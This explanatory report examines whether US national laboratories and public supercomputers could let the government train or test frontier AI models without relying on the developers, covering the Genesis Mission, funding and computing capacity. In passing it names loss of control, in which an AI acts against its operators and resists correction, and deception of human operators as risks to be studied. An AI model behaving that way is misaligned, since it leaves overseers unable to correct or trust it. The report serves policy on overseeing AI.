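# National laboratories and public supercomputers as independent government AI capacity

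## What are the national laboratories, and what would make a government's AI capacity independent?

Private companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Officials who must judge how dangerous such a model is usually learn about it from the company that built it, which chose the tests and what to publish, and has a product to sell. LawAI, a legal research institute, sees a "major knowledge gap" between companies' and governments' understanding of the technology and its risks. The White House finalised a framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but it is voluntary and has not been published, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

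One possible remedy is for the government to do more of the work itself. The 17 national laboratories of the Department of Energy (DOE) run some of the largest publicly owned computers in the world, and all now take part in the Genesis Mission, a DOE programme to speed up science with AI. Whether the laboratories could tell officials more about a frontier model than its maker already has depends partly on what kind of institutions they are.

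### From the bomb project to 17 laboratories

The laboratories grew out of the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. Its leaders set up an isolated site at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed the bomb, and another at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. After the war, Congress argued over whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the whole complex to a civilian commission, and DOE took it over in 1977.

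The government wanted to keep control of fissionable material without losing the university scientists and industrial firms that had made the project work. Its solution, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Corporate Overview* (2024), was the government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory. DOE owns and funds the laboratory and sets its mission, while a university, non-profit or company hires the staff and runs it. Stanford University, for example, runs the SLAC accelerator laboratory. Sixteen of the 17 laboratories still work this way, and the government itself operates the other, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964. DOE as a whole has about 15,700 federal employees and more than 95,000 contractor employees.

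Contractor management has a practical advantage for AI work. Many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply to the contractors' staff, as Gallo (2026) explains in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*. Federal purchasing rules also require the 16 laboratories to act "in the public interest with objectivity and independence" and to be free of organisational conflicts of interest. In return, they may see sensitive and proprietary data that an ordinary contractor would not, but they may not use that access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. An AI company might well be more willing to give a confidential model to a laboratory than to a rival, although the ban on competing does not cover the laboratory's parent organisation.

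A laboratory can be independent of industry without being independent of DOE. The department reviews each laboratory's contract before renewing it for up to five years, and keeps a field office beside each laboratory to supervise its daily operations. In 2013, three think tanks with differing politics complained that DOE officials were approving decisions in advance, and then checking them again, when those decisions belonged to research teams and laboratory managers. Others have faulted the department for supervising too little. Los Alamos shut down for seven months in 2004, at a cost of $370 million, after staff mishandled classified data and a laser partly blinded a student.

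DOE's Office of Science oversees 10 of the 17 laboratories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* (2024). These 10 focus on basic research and admit many outside scientists. Three others, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the semi-autonomous part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons. The remaining four answer to other DOE offices. By Gallo's figures, the three weapons laboratories accounted for about half of the $21.3 billion in federal research money that the 16 contractor-run laboratories spent in fiscal year 2024.

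### Who gets time on the computers

Oak Ridge has a supercomputer named Frontier, and Argonne, near Chicago, has one named Aurora. Most of the computing time on both goes to outside researchers. Under published rules, up to 60 per cent of the available hours go to INCITE, a yearly competition that the two laboratories run together (INCITE, 2024). Another 30 per cent goes to a DOE competition for projects that fit the department's mission, and the directors of the two computing centres hand out the last 10 per cent. INCITE (2026) gave the same division in April 2026.

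Panels of scientists rank the INCITE proposals by likely scientific impact, computing staff check that the code will run well on the machine, and a committee of managers makes the awards. Applicants may come from any country and from industry. A company can keep its results private if it pays the full cost of the computing. INCITE received 143 proposals for 2026 and chose 75 projects (INCITE, 2025). Rommie Amaro of the University of California, San Diego, got about 1.2 million node-hours on Frontier to study a protein on the surface of HIV. (A node-hour is one hour of work by one of the thousands of linked computers that make up the machine.) Venkatasubramanian Vishwanath of the University of Michigan got a million node-hours on Aurora to build AI models of materials.

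A yearly competition suits that kind of research but is too slow for an urgent test of a new AI model. Researchers who wanted INCITE time in 2027 had to apply between April and June 2026. DOE has more discretion over its own 30 per cent. Under the DOE Office of Science's *Proposal Submission Information*, officials weigh the department's priorities along with reviewers' comments. At NERSC, the computing centre at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, each Office of Science programme distributes its own pool of hours. The directors' 10 per cent is probably the quickest way to get computing time, since it has no annual deadline.

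The weapons laboratories share their machines under a different rule. *Advanced Technology System Scheduling Governance Model* (Ang, Carnes and colleagues, 2015) gave Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia a third each of every advanced machine, in six-month campaigns, and prioritized jobs according to the needs of the nuclear stockpile. It also reserved 15 per cent of the computing for urgent, unforeseen work. If NNSA still follows that rule, it could use the reserve to start an AI test without waiting for the next campaign. Any further time a laboratory spends on AI models would be taken from weapons work or science.

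### Training a model and testing one

An AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them, stored in files. Anyone with a copy of the files can run the model, modify it or pass it on without asking the developer.

Training sets the weights. The computer guesses the next word in a passage, compares its guess with the real word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve later guesses. It repeats this over trillions of words. Running a model means using the weights, without changing them, to produce an answer, such as a chatbot's reply to a question.

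Both activities consist of arithmetic, which is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 2.5 kilos of apples by a price of $3.20 per kilo. The size of a training run is measured by its total FLOP, and the speed of a computer by the FLOP it performs per second. At its peak speed of two quintillion FLOP per second, Frontier would perform about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP in a day.

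An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Elicitation is the work of getting the model to show its full ability in the test, through better instructions, extra tools or further training. A person who can drive may still fail a driving test if she takes it in an unfamiliar car without her glasses, and a poorly elicited model may fail an evaluation in the same way. This is unsafe when an evaluation tests for dangerous abilities, because officials are told that the model cannot do something that it can.

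Training and evaluating AI models require different resources. A frontier training run needs many thousands of chips for weeks or months, an enormous collection of text, and engineers who have done it before. An evaluation needs a copy of the model or a connection to one, a set of tasks, and people who can judge the answers. A government may therefore be able to evaluate frontier models even if it can't train one. The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 bill, had separate provisions for the two capacities. One called for DOE to develop its own large AI models, and another called for it to run a programme evaluating the risks of AI systems.

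The ability to train large models would help a government judge risk, but only to a limited extent. Government scientists who had trained such a model would better understand how these models acquire their abilities, and they could retrain a company's model as part of elicitation if they had its weights. They would still know little about a model that a company was about to release until they had tested it.

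### Seven questions about independence

A government has independent AI capacity if it can train or test models without the permission, products or staff of the companies it is evaluating. This independence comes in degrees and has several parts, which can be assessed separately with seven questions.

| Question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| Who owns the building? | The owner of a rented data centre sets the terms on which a government may use it. |
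| Who makes the chips? | A supplier can raise its prices, deliver late or serve a larger customer first. |
| Who writes the software? | A laboratory cannot easily inspect or repair a program that its vendor keeps secret. |
| Who holds the weights? | Without them, testers see only what the company's own service returns. |
| Who supplies the data? | A company that has seen the test questions can train its model to pass. |
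| Who employs the experts? | Testers who need the company's engineers to get good results also depend on their candour. |
| Who can refuse access? | A company that lends a model voluntarily can stop lending it. |

The government is largely independent in the operating system of El Capitan, the NNSA supercomputer at Livermore, but depends on companies for its chips. It owns the site. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, experts from the three weapons laboratories develop their own operating system software for such machines, but El Capitan's processors come from AMD and the network that links them comes from HPE. Owning El Capitan also would not give NNSA the weights of any commercial model. Its staff could download an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may copy, but they would have to ask the company for any other model.

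Owning the building is the easiest of the seven for DOE, although Gallo cites a 2024 government report that found the laboratories were 46 years old on average and nearly 40 per cent of DOE facilities were substandard or inadequate. Chips are much harder. Just Security, a law and policy journal, says only a handful of firms are involved in making the specialised chips for frontier models, including Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and Samsung, and no national laboratory could replace them.

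For evaluating a model, however, dependence on chip makers is probably a smaller problem than dependence on AI developers. AMD has already delivered El Capitan's processors, so it could delay the next machine but has no obvious way to stop a test on this one. A developer that keeps its model's weights on its own servers can end a test the same day. The law offers only limited help. According to Just Security, California and New York laws require developers to disclose what their models can do but give regulators no power to halt a release.

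### Three kinds of risk, and who decides

Frontier risk is the chance of severe harm from frontier models, and it takes three main forms. A model could break into computer systems or help someone else do so. It could help someone make or use a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. The third form is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. The U.S. Senate bill would have required DOE to study all three, and its list of risks included malware, information about nuclear weapons, deception of human operators, and autonomous action that conflicts with human intentions.

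The weapons laboratories are better placed to test AI models for knowledge of nuclear weapon design than for loss of control. To grade a model's answer about weapon design, a tester has to know the right answer, which is secret, and the laboratories hold it. They have no comparable archive for loss of control, where the tester is looking for a tendency in the model's behaviour rather than checking answers against secret information.

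Even an excellent test produces only a finding. An official judgement exists once a government body adopts a conclusion about the risk and acts on it, perhaps by pressing the company to delay the model's release. Suppose a chemist at Livermore shows that a model gives correct, usable instructions for making a nerve agent. Before there is an official judgement, someone has to decide whether the instructions go beyond what a good library offers, how many people could follow them, and what harm a delay would do. The chemist can help with the first question, but the second requires intelligence about possible attackers, and the third requires a political choice that the laboratory has no authority to make. Its staff work for a contractor and give advice, which DOE or another agency can set aside.

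Findings can also come under political pressure before they reach senior officials. The government's main testing body for AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, which news reports have called CAISSI since October 2026. Officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the center is tiny, lacks a permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. None of this proves that anyone has altered a result, but while the research stays unpublished, outsiders cannot compare the staff's findings with the government's conclusions.

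## What do FASST and the Genesis Mission set out to build?

The Department of Energy (DOE) has had two plans for turning its laboratories into a national AI programme. The first, Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), dates from 2024 and never got past the planning stage, according to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The Genesis Mission replaced FASST in November 2025 and is now funding research. Both are mainly plans to do science with AI. FASST also included work on the dangers of AI, but the executive order behind Genesis does not mention such work.

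### FASST, 2022 to 2024

FASST grew out of workshops the laboratories held in 2022, which led to a report in May 2023. More than 1,300 researchers contributed to DOE's planning in these years, according to *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology*, a set of slides by Rick Stevens of Argonne. The planners settled on six uses of AI, including robots that run experiments, fast models that imitate slow computer simulations, and foundation models for scientific knowledge. A foundation model is a large model trained on a broad range of data that people can adapt to many tasks.

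In October 2023 President Biden also ordered DOE to develop tools for testing whether AI models could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats, and guardrails against those threats. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

DOE announced FASST in May 2024 with four pillars: data, computing, models and applications. The department would prepare its scientific data for training AI, build computers suited to AI, use them to train foundation models, and adapt those models to particular jobs. In Stevens's outline, some foundation models would serve open science and others national security, and DOE would train both kinds on ordinary text and code as well as scientific data. He listed 11 possible models on subjects from particle physics to carbon storage.

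Stevens wrote that the United States clearly led in commercial AI, but he admitted that its government was behind and was investing too little in frontier AI outside defence. One of his charts showed companies replacing universities as the main source of important machine-learning systems. He added that the government had concentrated on reducing AI's risks when it could have been investing to exploit the technology.

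Even so, Stevens wanted DOE in charge partly because of risk. A government that wants to regulate AI needs experts independent of the AI industry, and he thought DOE could provide them as a "trusted neutral party". This is the basic case for independent capacity, although neutral experts would still have needed access to the companies' models.

The Department of Energy's roadmap followed on 16 July 2024. In *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2024), the department said it aimed to build the world's most powerful scientific AI systems and promised they would be "safe, trustworthy". It also planned to use them to study how AI systems behave at large scale.

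All this needed money from Congress. The Department of Energy AI Act, a U.S. Senate bill from the same month, would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, though Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. The bill had the same four components as FASST. It would have set up at least eight AI research centres at the laboratories, each with at least $30 million a year, and required DOE to hire and train at least 500 researchers.

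The bill's definition of frontier AI included any model with more than a trillion parameters (roughly, weights). Stevens put GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models, at about 1.8 trillion. In addition to the programme for evaluating risks, the bill gave DOE three years to start research on safety and alignment, meaning work to make AI systems behave as people intend. The bill lapsed at the end of that Congress.

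### What the 2025 order requires

President Trump signed Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, on 24 November 2025. Its opening section describes a race for "global technology dominance" in AI and compares the effort with the Manhattan Project. The Secretary of Energy must carry out the order, and the President's science adviser provides general leadership. Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, runs the mission day to day.

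DOE must mainly build the American Science and Security Platform. The platform is to combine the laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud computing with scientific data, AI models, design and simulation software, and equipment that can run experiments automatically. It will also include AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out a task in many steps. An agent might propose a new alloy, simulate it, and use the result to choose the next alloy to try.

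The order asks for "domain-specific" foundation models, meaning models for particular sciences. IFP agrees that many of the mission's goals will need specially built models because ordinary chatbots won't be good enough. But a model trained only on particle accelerator readings has little in common with a frontier model. It can't write malware or persuade an operator to do something. Building one would therefore teach the laboratories little about how a general-purpose system might cause harm.

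The order gives the Secretary a series of deadlines, which run from the day of signing.

| Deadline | What the Secretary must do |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 (60 days) | List at least 20 national science and technology challenges |
| 22 February 2026 (90 days) | Identify available computers, storage and networks, including those of companies |
| 24 March 2026 (120 days) | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more |
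| 22 July 2026 (240 days) | Review the laboratories' robotic research facilities |
| 21 August 2026 (270 days) | Seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge |
| 24 November 2026 (one year) | Report to the President, and again every year |

The August deadline is weak because the Secretary only has to "seek to demonstrate" a first working version of the platform, and even that depends on available funding.

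The platform must meet federal standards for classified information, cybersecurity and supply chains, and DOE must vet everyone who wants to use it. Outside partners who use the government's data, models or computers must also obey privacy and export laws.

DOE has to write standard agreements with those partners for joint research and for sharing data and models. It must also decide who will own, license and sell the results, including inventions from AI-directed experiments. The order leaves these terms open, except that partnerships should protect federal research assets and "maximize public benefit".

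The order contains no provision for testing frontier models for danger. The only evaluation it mentions is of experimental results and the mission's progress. The Secretary's yearly report must cover the platform's capabilities, users, discoveries and partnerships, but need not cover harmful abilities or loss of control. The words "safe" and "trustworthy", which were prominent in the FASST announcement, do not appear in the order.

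The order does not direct DOE to test models, though DOE may still do so under other authority. LawAI sees the order as a good opportunity to modernise oversight of research that could be used for harm as well as good, since the platform will speed up work in fields such as biotechnology. Such oversight would be a useful safeguard, but it would mainly cover what scientists do with AI.

### What DOE has done in a year

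DOE announced its first awards, worth $320 million, within three weeks of the order. Most went to the national laboratories (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, 2025). Some of the money was for programmes DOE had already planned, and a few of the competitions had opened in 2024. The department presented the awards as the start of the platform, which it hopes will double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade (insideHPC, *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science*, 2025).

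Argonne received $30 million for the Transformational AI Models Consortium, which is to build "self-improving" models for several sciences. Four laboratories shared $40 million for the American Science Cloud, which scientists will use to find data and models and run them on Department of Energy (DOE) or commercial computers. DOE's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* lists 17 initial partners, including the computing centres at Oak Ridge, Argonne and Berkeley, that will supply the cloud with computing, data or networks.

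Gil told the House Science Committee that month that "the data is the heart of the equation". He wants people to prepare data that models can learn from, field by field across the sciences. One of the 26 challenges DOE published in February 2026 is to digitise eight decades of nuclear research. Another is to make decisions about the electricity grid 20 to 100 times faster.

By July the list had grown to 33, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). IFP thought even 26 was too many. It pointed out that the Manhattan Project had one goal, and argued that DOE would win support from Congress more easily if it chose a few measurable results.

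In March 2026 DOE opened a $293 million competition for research teams. A small team could ask for $500,000 to $750,000 and had nine months to show that AI improved a particular piece of research. Larger teams could ask for $6 million to $15 million over three years. DOE chose 278 projects in July. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four, according to DOE's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). DOE kept the right to drop a project before settling the terms of its award.

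Idaho National Laboratory leads the largest project, Prometheus, which will receive $60 million over three years. It aims to halve the time it takes to develop a nuclear reactor and the cost of running one, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026).

In October DOE added 12 large projects, worth $159 million, and six small ones. In one of them Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a digital twin, a detailed computer model, of its experimental fusion machine. In another the University of California San Diego will enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold. The October projects are much like the July ones. DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives the first year's total as 297 projects, one more than the sum of the two announcements. "Super Intelligence" is the department's new term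 for AI.

In *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), the Department of Energy sums up the year by saying it has "laid the foundation for a new era of scientific discovery". That seems about right. The department has chosen its partners and projects, but most of the 297 teams had only a few months to work before the end of the year, and it is too early to say whether AI has made them more productive.

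### Money appropriated, requested and pledged

The order commits no money. Officials and reporters have since attached amounts to Genesis, but these are of very different kinds and some overlap, so they cannot simply be added up.

| Amount | What it is for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $265 million | AI work at DOE ($150 million) and at NNSA ($115 million) | Appropriated in a law of July 2025 |
| $320 million | First awards, December 2025 | Awarded, partly from that law |
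| $293 million | Competition for research teams | Projects chosen in July and October 2026 |
| $1.2 billion | DOE's new Office of AI and Quantum | Requested for 2027 |
| More than $5 billion | Contributions from more than 15 federal agencies | Pledged |
| More than $800 million | Contributions from members of a partners' consortium | Pledged, partly in computing and access to models |

Most of the money for the first awards and the competition comes from DOE's regular budget, according to IFP. The last line of the table comes from the Department of Energy (2026) and is separate from federal spending.

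The new office would use the $1.2 billion to support three AI supercomputers at Oak Ridge and Argonne, improve the buildings around them and work on quantum computing. Zhang (2026), in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*, writes that the administration wants to take the money from hydrogen projects that Congress funded under President Biden. When IFP wrote in mid-2026, the House had signalled that it would leave out the $1.2 billion, and the Senate had not decided. In late November, Gil was still making the case to Congress for more money, as he had been for months, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

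The $5 billion in the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) covers the whole government, and the agencies' contributions include data and research facilities as well as grants. The White House did not say how much each agency would give. Skinner (2026) wrote that DOE's 278 projects would share up to $5 billion, but the competition they won was worth $293 million.

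Some of the funding appears in the agencies' own announcements. The Defense Department expects to commit more than $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in 2027. Part of this is for a biosecurity computing project with Livermore, which starts at $30 million and could reach $150 million in its second year. The National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $400 million over four years for 20 automated laboratories, $83 million for data centres and services, and $100 million for new datasets. Together these come to about $2.1 billion, well over half of which depends on the 2027 budget.

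Little of the $5 billion appears to be extra money for science. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told a House committee that the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026). He also said that total federal research funding would fall in 2027.

### Has Genesis taken money from other research?

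In late 2025 DOE created separate offices for fusion and for AI and quantum computing, outside its Office of Science. Adrian Cho reported in *Science* fears that the Office of Science would shrink and become an "office of misfit research". The administration then asked Congress to cut that office's budget by 13 per cent in 2027, to $7.14 billion. Its biological and environmental research would lose 54 per cent, while its computing division would lose only 1 per cent.

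There were similar complaints about the President's proposal to cut NSF's budget by 55 per cent. Ramzanali, of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told Tech Policy Press that he welcomed DOE's competition but worried about announcing it alongside such a cut (*Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*).

Gil rejects the charge. In December 2025 he told Congress that the new offices would be "complementary" to basic science and were possible only because earlier investment in it had succeeded. Zhang (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that when asked about it again a year later, Gil disputed claims that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis.

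The published figures show that Genesis relies on DOE's ordinary budget, but they don't prove that it has taken money from other scientists. The first awards and the competition total $613 million. Congress provided $265 million for AI in the 2025 law, so even if DOE spent all of that on these projects, it would still need about $350 million from elsewhere, this year or later. IFP says some of the money went to work that the Office of Science was already funding. In those cases DOE has renamed an existing project, and nobody has lost funding. But where DOE has started a new project without a larger budget, some other project must have missed out on funding. Zhang describes the first awards as a mixture of old plans and new ones, which suggests that both have happened.

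A programme for testing frontier models would have to compete for the same money unless Congress paid for it separately.

### Scientific discovery and frontier risk

Almost all the work DOE has announced under Genesis is about scientific discovery and engineering. The $293 million competition had 21 topics, including fusion, water supplies, microchips and particle accelerators. The topic closest to AI risk was cybersecurity for scientific work that uses AI. In July the White House described 18 challenges, three of them under the heading of emerging threats. Those three use AI to address dangers other than AI itself, by detecting biological threats, tracing nuclear material to its source and developing materials for the nuclear deterrent.

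Gil told the House committee that he would measure success by computing capacity, the size and quality of the data, how well the models solve problems, and whether scientists use them. A programme could do well on all four without finding out whether a frontier model was dangerous.

NNSA may be doing more than this. It is handling the security challenges separately from the competition, and a week after the order it asked for information on "transformational AI capabilities for national security". Some of its work is bound to be secret, but the security challenges the government has described are about using AI to design weapons, make materials and detect threats.

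The models consortium is the main exception in the public programme, with one team for model evaluation and another for safety and security. DOE says the consortium's teams make reusable software and work with the scientists on the challenges, so these two teams probably mostly check that DOE's own models are accurate and secure. Even if the consortium spent all of its $30 million on frontier risk, that would be about 5 per cent of the $613 million.

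Laboratory staff may still learn something about AI risk incidentally through Genesis. They will build agents that run experiments with little supervision, and will see some of those agents fail. They will also work on models that improve themselves, one of the abilities that people worried about loss of control most want to understand. But the order does not require anyone to study those failures as evidence about frontier models, or to report them to the officials who have to judge the risk.

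## Could public supercomputers train a frontier model?

The computers DOE runs today could not train a model on the scale of the largest ones of 2026. Solstice, the biggest machine DOE has announced, could do about as much arithmetic in three months as it took to train the largest models of mid-2025. But Solstice has no opening date, and it is not clear who will pay for it.

### The machines

DOE's three largest working computers, Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan, are exascale machines, meaning each can do at least a quintillion (10¹⁸) high-precision calculations a second. Scientists use them mainly for simulation. Since 2025 DOE has announced newer machines, most of them meant for both AI and simulation. The chips in the table are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which suit AI training because they do thousands of simple calculations at once.

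| Machine | Laboratory | Main chips | Power and cost | Opening and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Oak Ridge | About 38,000 AMD MI250X | 29 MW | Installed 2021, in use |
| Aurora | Argonne | About 64,000 Intel GPU Max | 39 MW | Installed 2023, in use |
| El Capitan | Livermore | About 44,000 AMD MI300A | About 30 MW; $600 million | In use since 2024 |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | About 10,000 AMD MI355X | $1 billion together with Discovery | Open since November 2026 |
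| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | – | Due in 2026, unfinished in May |
| Doudna | Berkeley | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Two to three times the power of its predecessor | Due in late 2026, users in 2027 |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X | See Lux | Due in 2028 |
| Mission and Vision | Los Alamos | Nvidia Vera Rubin | – | Planned |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia, Blackwell or Vera Rubin | – | Announced, no opening date |

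The power figures for Frontier and Aurora come from *Advanced Scientific Computing Research (ASCR)* (Finkel, 2026), slides by the acting head of DOE's scientific computing programme. The price of El Capitan comes from AIwire (2025), which also reports that DOE spent more than $1.8 billion over eight years to reach exascale.

Lux is the first of the newer machines to open. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2025) announced it together with Discovery and, according to AIP, planned to have it running early in 2026. Amir (2026), in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, did not report it live until November. According to Converge Digest, the $1 billion for the two machines comes from DOE, AMD, HPE and other partners, so it is not all public money.

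Equinox may be late too. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* promised immediate construction and delivery in 2026. In May, gentic.news reported that Argonne was still setting it up. Dell is building Doudna for the computing centre at Berkeley. Nvidia estimates in insideHPC's *DOE Announces 'Doudna' Dell-NVIDIA Supercomputer at NERSC* (2025) that it should produce more than 10 times the scientific output of the centre's present machine. Particle News gives its completion date as late 2026. The two Los Alamos machines are further off. NNSA presented its plans for them in July, in the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026).

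Solstice matters most for training, but its plans are the least clear. Argonne first described it as having 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. If gentic.news is right, the plan by May 2026 was to use the next generation, Vera Rubin. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who publishes notes on these machines, found it unclear who was paying for Solstice or where it would be located.

In July Argonne asked companies and universities how they would build, run and finance an AI computing centre on its site. The centre would have about 100,000 GPUs, which Nvidia had already agreed to supply (Smith, *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*, 2026). Argonne wanted to use little taxpayer money and estimated that the first phase would need at least $6 billion of private investment within 18 months (Washington Technology, *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for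 AI supercomputing center*, 2026). The centre is probably Solstice under another name or a replacement for it, because the laboratory, supplier and number of chips are the same, though neither report mentions Solstice. If so, Argonne was still looking for the money about nine months after Solstice was announced.

### Why the list of fastest computers misleads about AI

Officials and journalists usually compare supercomputers by their rank on the TOP500, a list published every June and November. In November 2026, Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan held three of the top four places, behind LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

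The list measures how fast a computer solves an enormous set of linear equations using 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits. Simulating a warhead or the climate requires that precision because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. Training an AI model requires less, because each step changes the weights only slightly and later steps correct for earlier errors. Developers can therefore use 16-bit numbers, which carry two to four significant digits, or even 8-bit ones. Chips can do many more of these lower-precision calculations in the same time.

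The ratio of 16-bit to 64-bit speed depends on the chip. One Rubin GPU does 4,000 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, according to specifications published by Wccftech. That is about 120 times its general 64-bit speed of 33 trillion, and 20 times the 200 trillion it reaches in 64-bit matrix multiplication. LineShine is at the opposite extreme. It topped the list of fastest supercomputers without any GPUs (James, 2026, *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*), so its ranking is poor evidence that it could train a large model quickly.

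The DOE machines also rank differently for AI. Aurora is below Frontier on the TOP500, but the department's 2027 budget request, *Advanced Scientific Computing Research*, describes Aurora as its "most AI capable system". Lux entered the list in 14th place, according to *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026), but by AMD's own 16-bit ratings its 10,000 chips are together about 70 per cent faster than Frontier's 38,000.

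Quoting speeds at low precision can also make a new machine sound faster than it is. The advertised speed of Solstice with Rubin chips is 5,000 exaflops, or 5,000 quintillion operations a second, using 4-bit numbers. TechSpot gives 100 petaflops (a tenth of an exaflop) at 4 bits for a pair of Rubin chips, and 50,000 pairs make exactly 5,000 exaflops. That is almost 3,000 times El Capitan's measured speed of 1.74 exaflops in Finkel's slides, but in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic the same chips would reach about 3.3 exaflops, roughly twice El Capitan's speed.

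Companies' AI clusters are mostly missing from the TOP500 because entry is voluntary. Only 27 new systems joined in November 2026, the fewest in the list's history. The headline of *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) gives a likely explanation, that AI data centres are absorbing the new hardware.

### The public share of AI computing

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) tried to count the machines that the TOP500 misses. They searched company announcements, news and existing lists, and recorded about 500 systems that opened between 2019 and early 2025. To qualify, a system had to be on one campus, use chips suited to AI training, and have at least 1 per cent of the speed of the world's leading AI machine when it opened. They estimated growth rates from the 57 systems that ranked in the world's top 10 when they opened, and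 ownership shares from 470 systems, including some older ones.

In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, a DOE machine at Oak Ridge with 27,648 Nvidia chips. By March 2025 it was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. Colossus had 200,000 chips, needed about 300 megawatts, and was more than 50 times as fast as Summit. Its hardware cost an estimated $7 billion. Over the same period, companies' share of the computing power in the dataset rose from 40 to 80 per cent, and the public share fell below 20 per cent.

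The speed of the leading public systems grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, while the speed of companies' leading systems grew by a factor of 2.7. At those rates, the ratio of the best company system's speed to the best public system's doubles about every two years.

The dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing, so the exact shares are uncertain. Pilz and colleagues think the overall distribution is representative. If anything, they have probably overstated the public share, because Google rarely announces where it installs its own chips and public laboratories like to publicise new machines. Any secret government computers would make the true public share higher, but they would have to be enormous to change the overall distribution much.

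Since then the gap has almost certainly widened. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. According to *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026), xAI's successor, SpaceXAI, planned in September 2026 to add 660,000 GPUs within the year, for a total of about 1.44 million. Solstice's 100,000 GPUs would equal about 15 per cent of that addition. Even with Blackwell chips, Solstice would be only slightly faster at 16 bits than Colossus was in March 2025.

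Slides on the Genesis Mission from Idaho National Laboratory give a more flattering figure for DOE's supercomputers, over 4 zettaFLOPs (4,000 exaflops) at about 230 megawatts. A footnote says these are low-precision operations. The slides don't list the machines, but the total must include some that DOE has yet to open. Frontier, Aurora, El Capitan and Lux total well under 1 zettaFLOP at the low precisions chip makers advertise, even with Equinox added. Most of the 4 zettaFLOPs has to come from something like Solstice. NVIDIA rated Solstice and Equinox at a combined 2.2 zettaFLOPs when both were to have Blackwell chips.

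The slide's power figure of 230 megawatts also supports this. Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan together use about 98 megawatts. If Solstice needed 1.5 kilowatts per chip, as Colossus did, it would add 150 megawatts, bringing the total to about 248, close to the slide's figure.

Power is also a fairer basis for comparison than advertised speed, because switching to 4-bit numbers can inflate the speed figure. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (2026) lists Colossus 2, the largest company site in operation, at an estimated 946 megawatts. All of DOE's supercomputers together, including some not yet built, would need about a quarter as much. They are also spread over several laboratories, which makes it much harder to combine them for one training run.

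### A 90-day training run, step by step

The size of a training run is easy to estimate:

total FLOP = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

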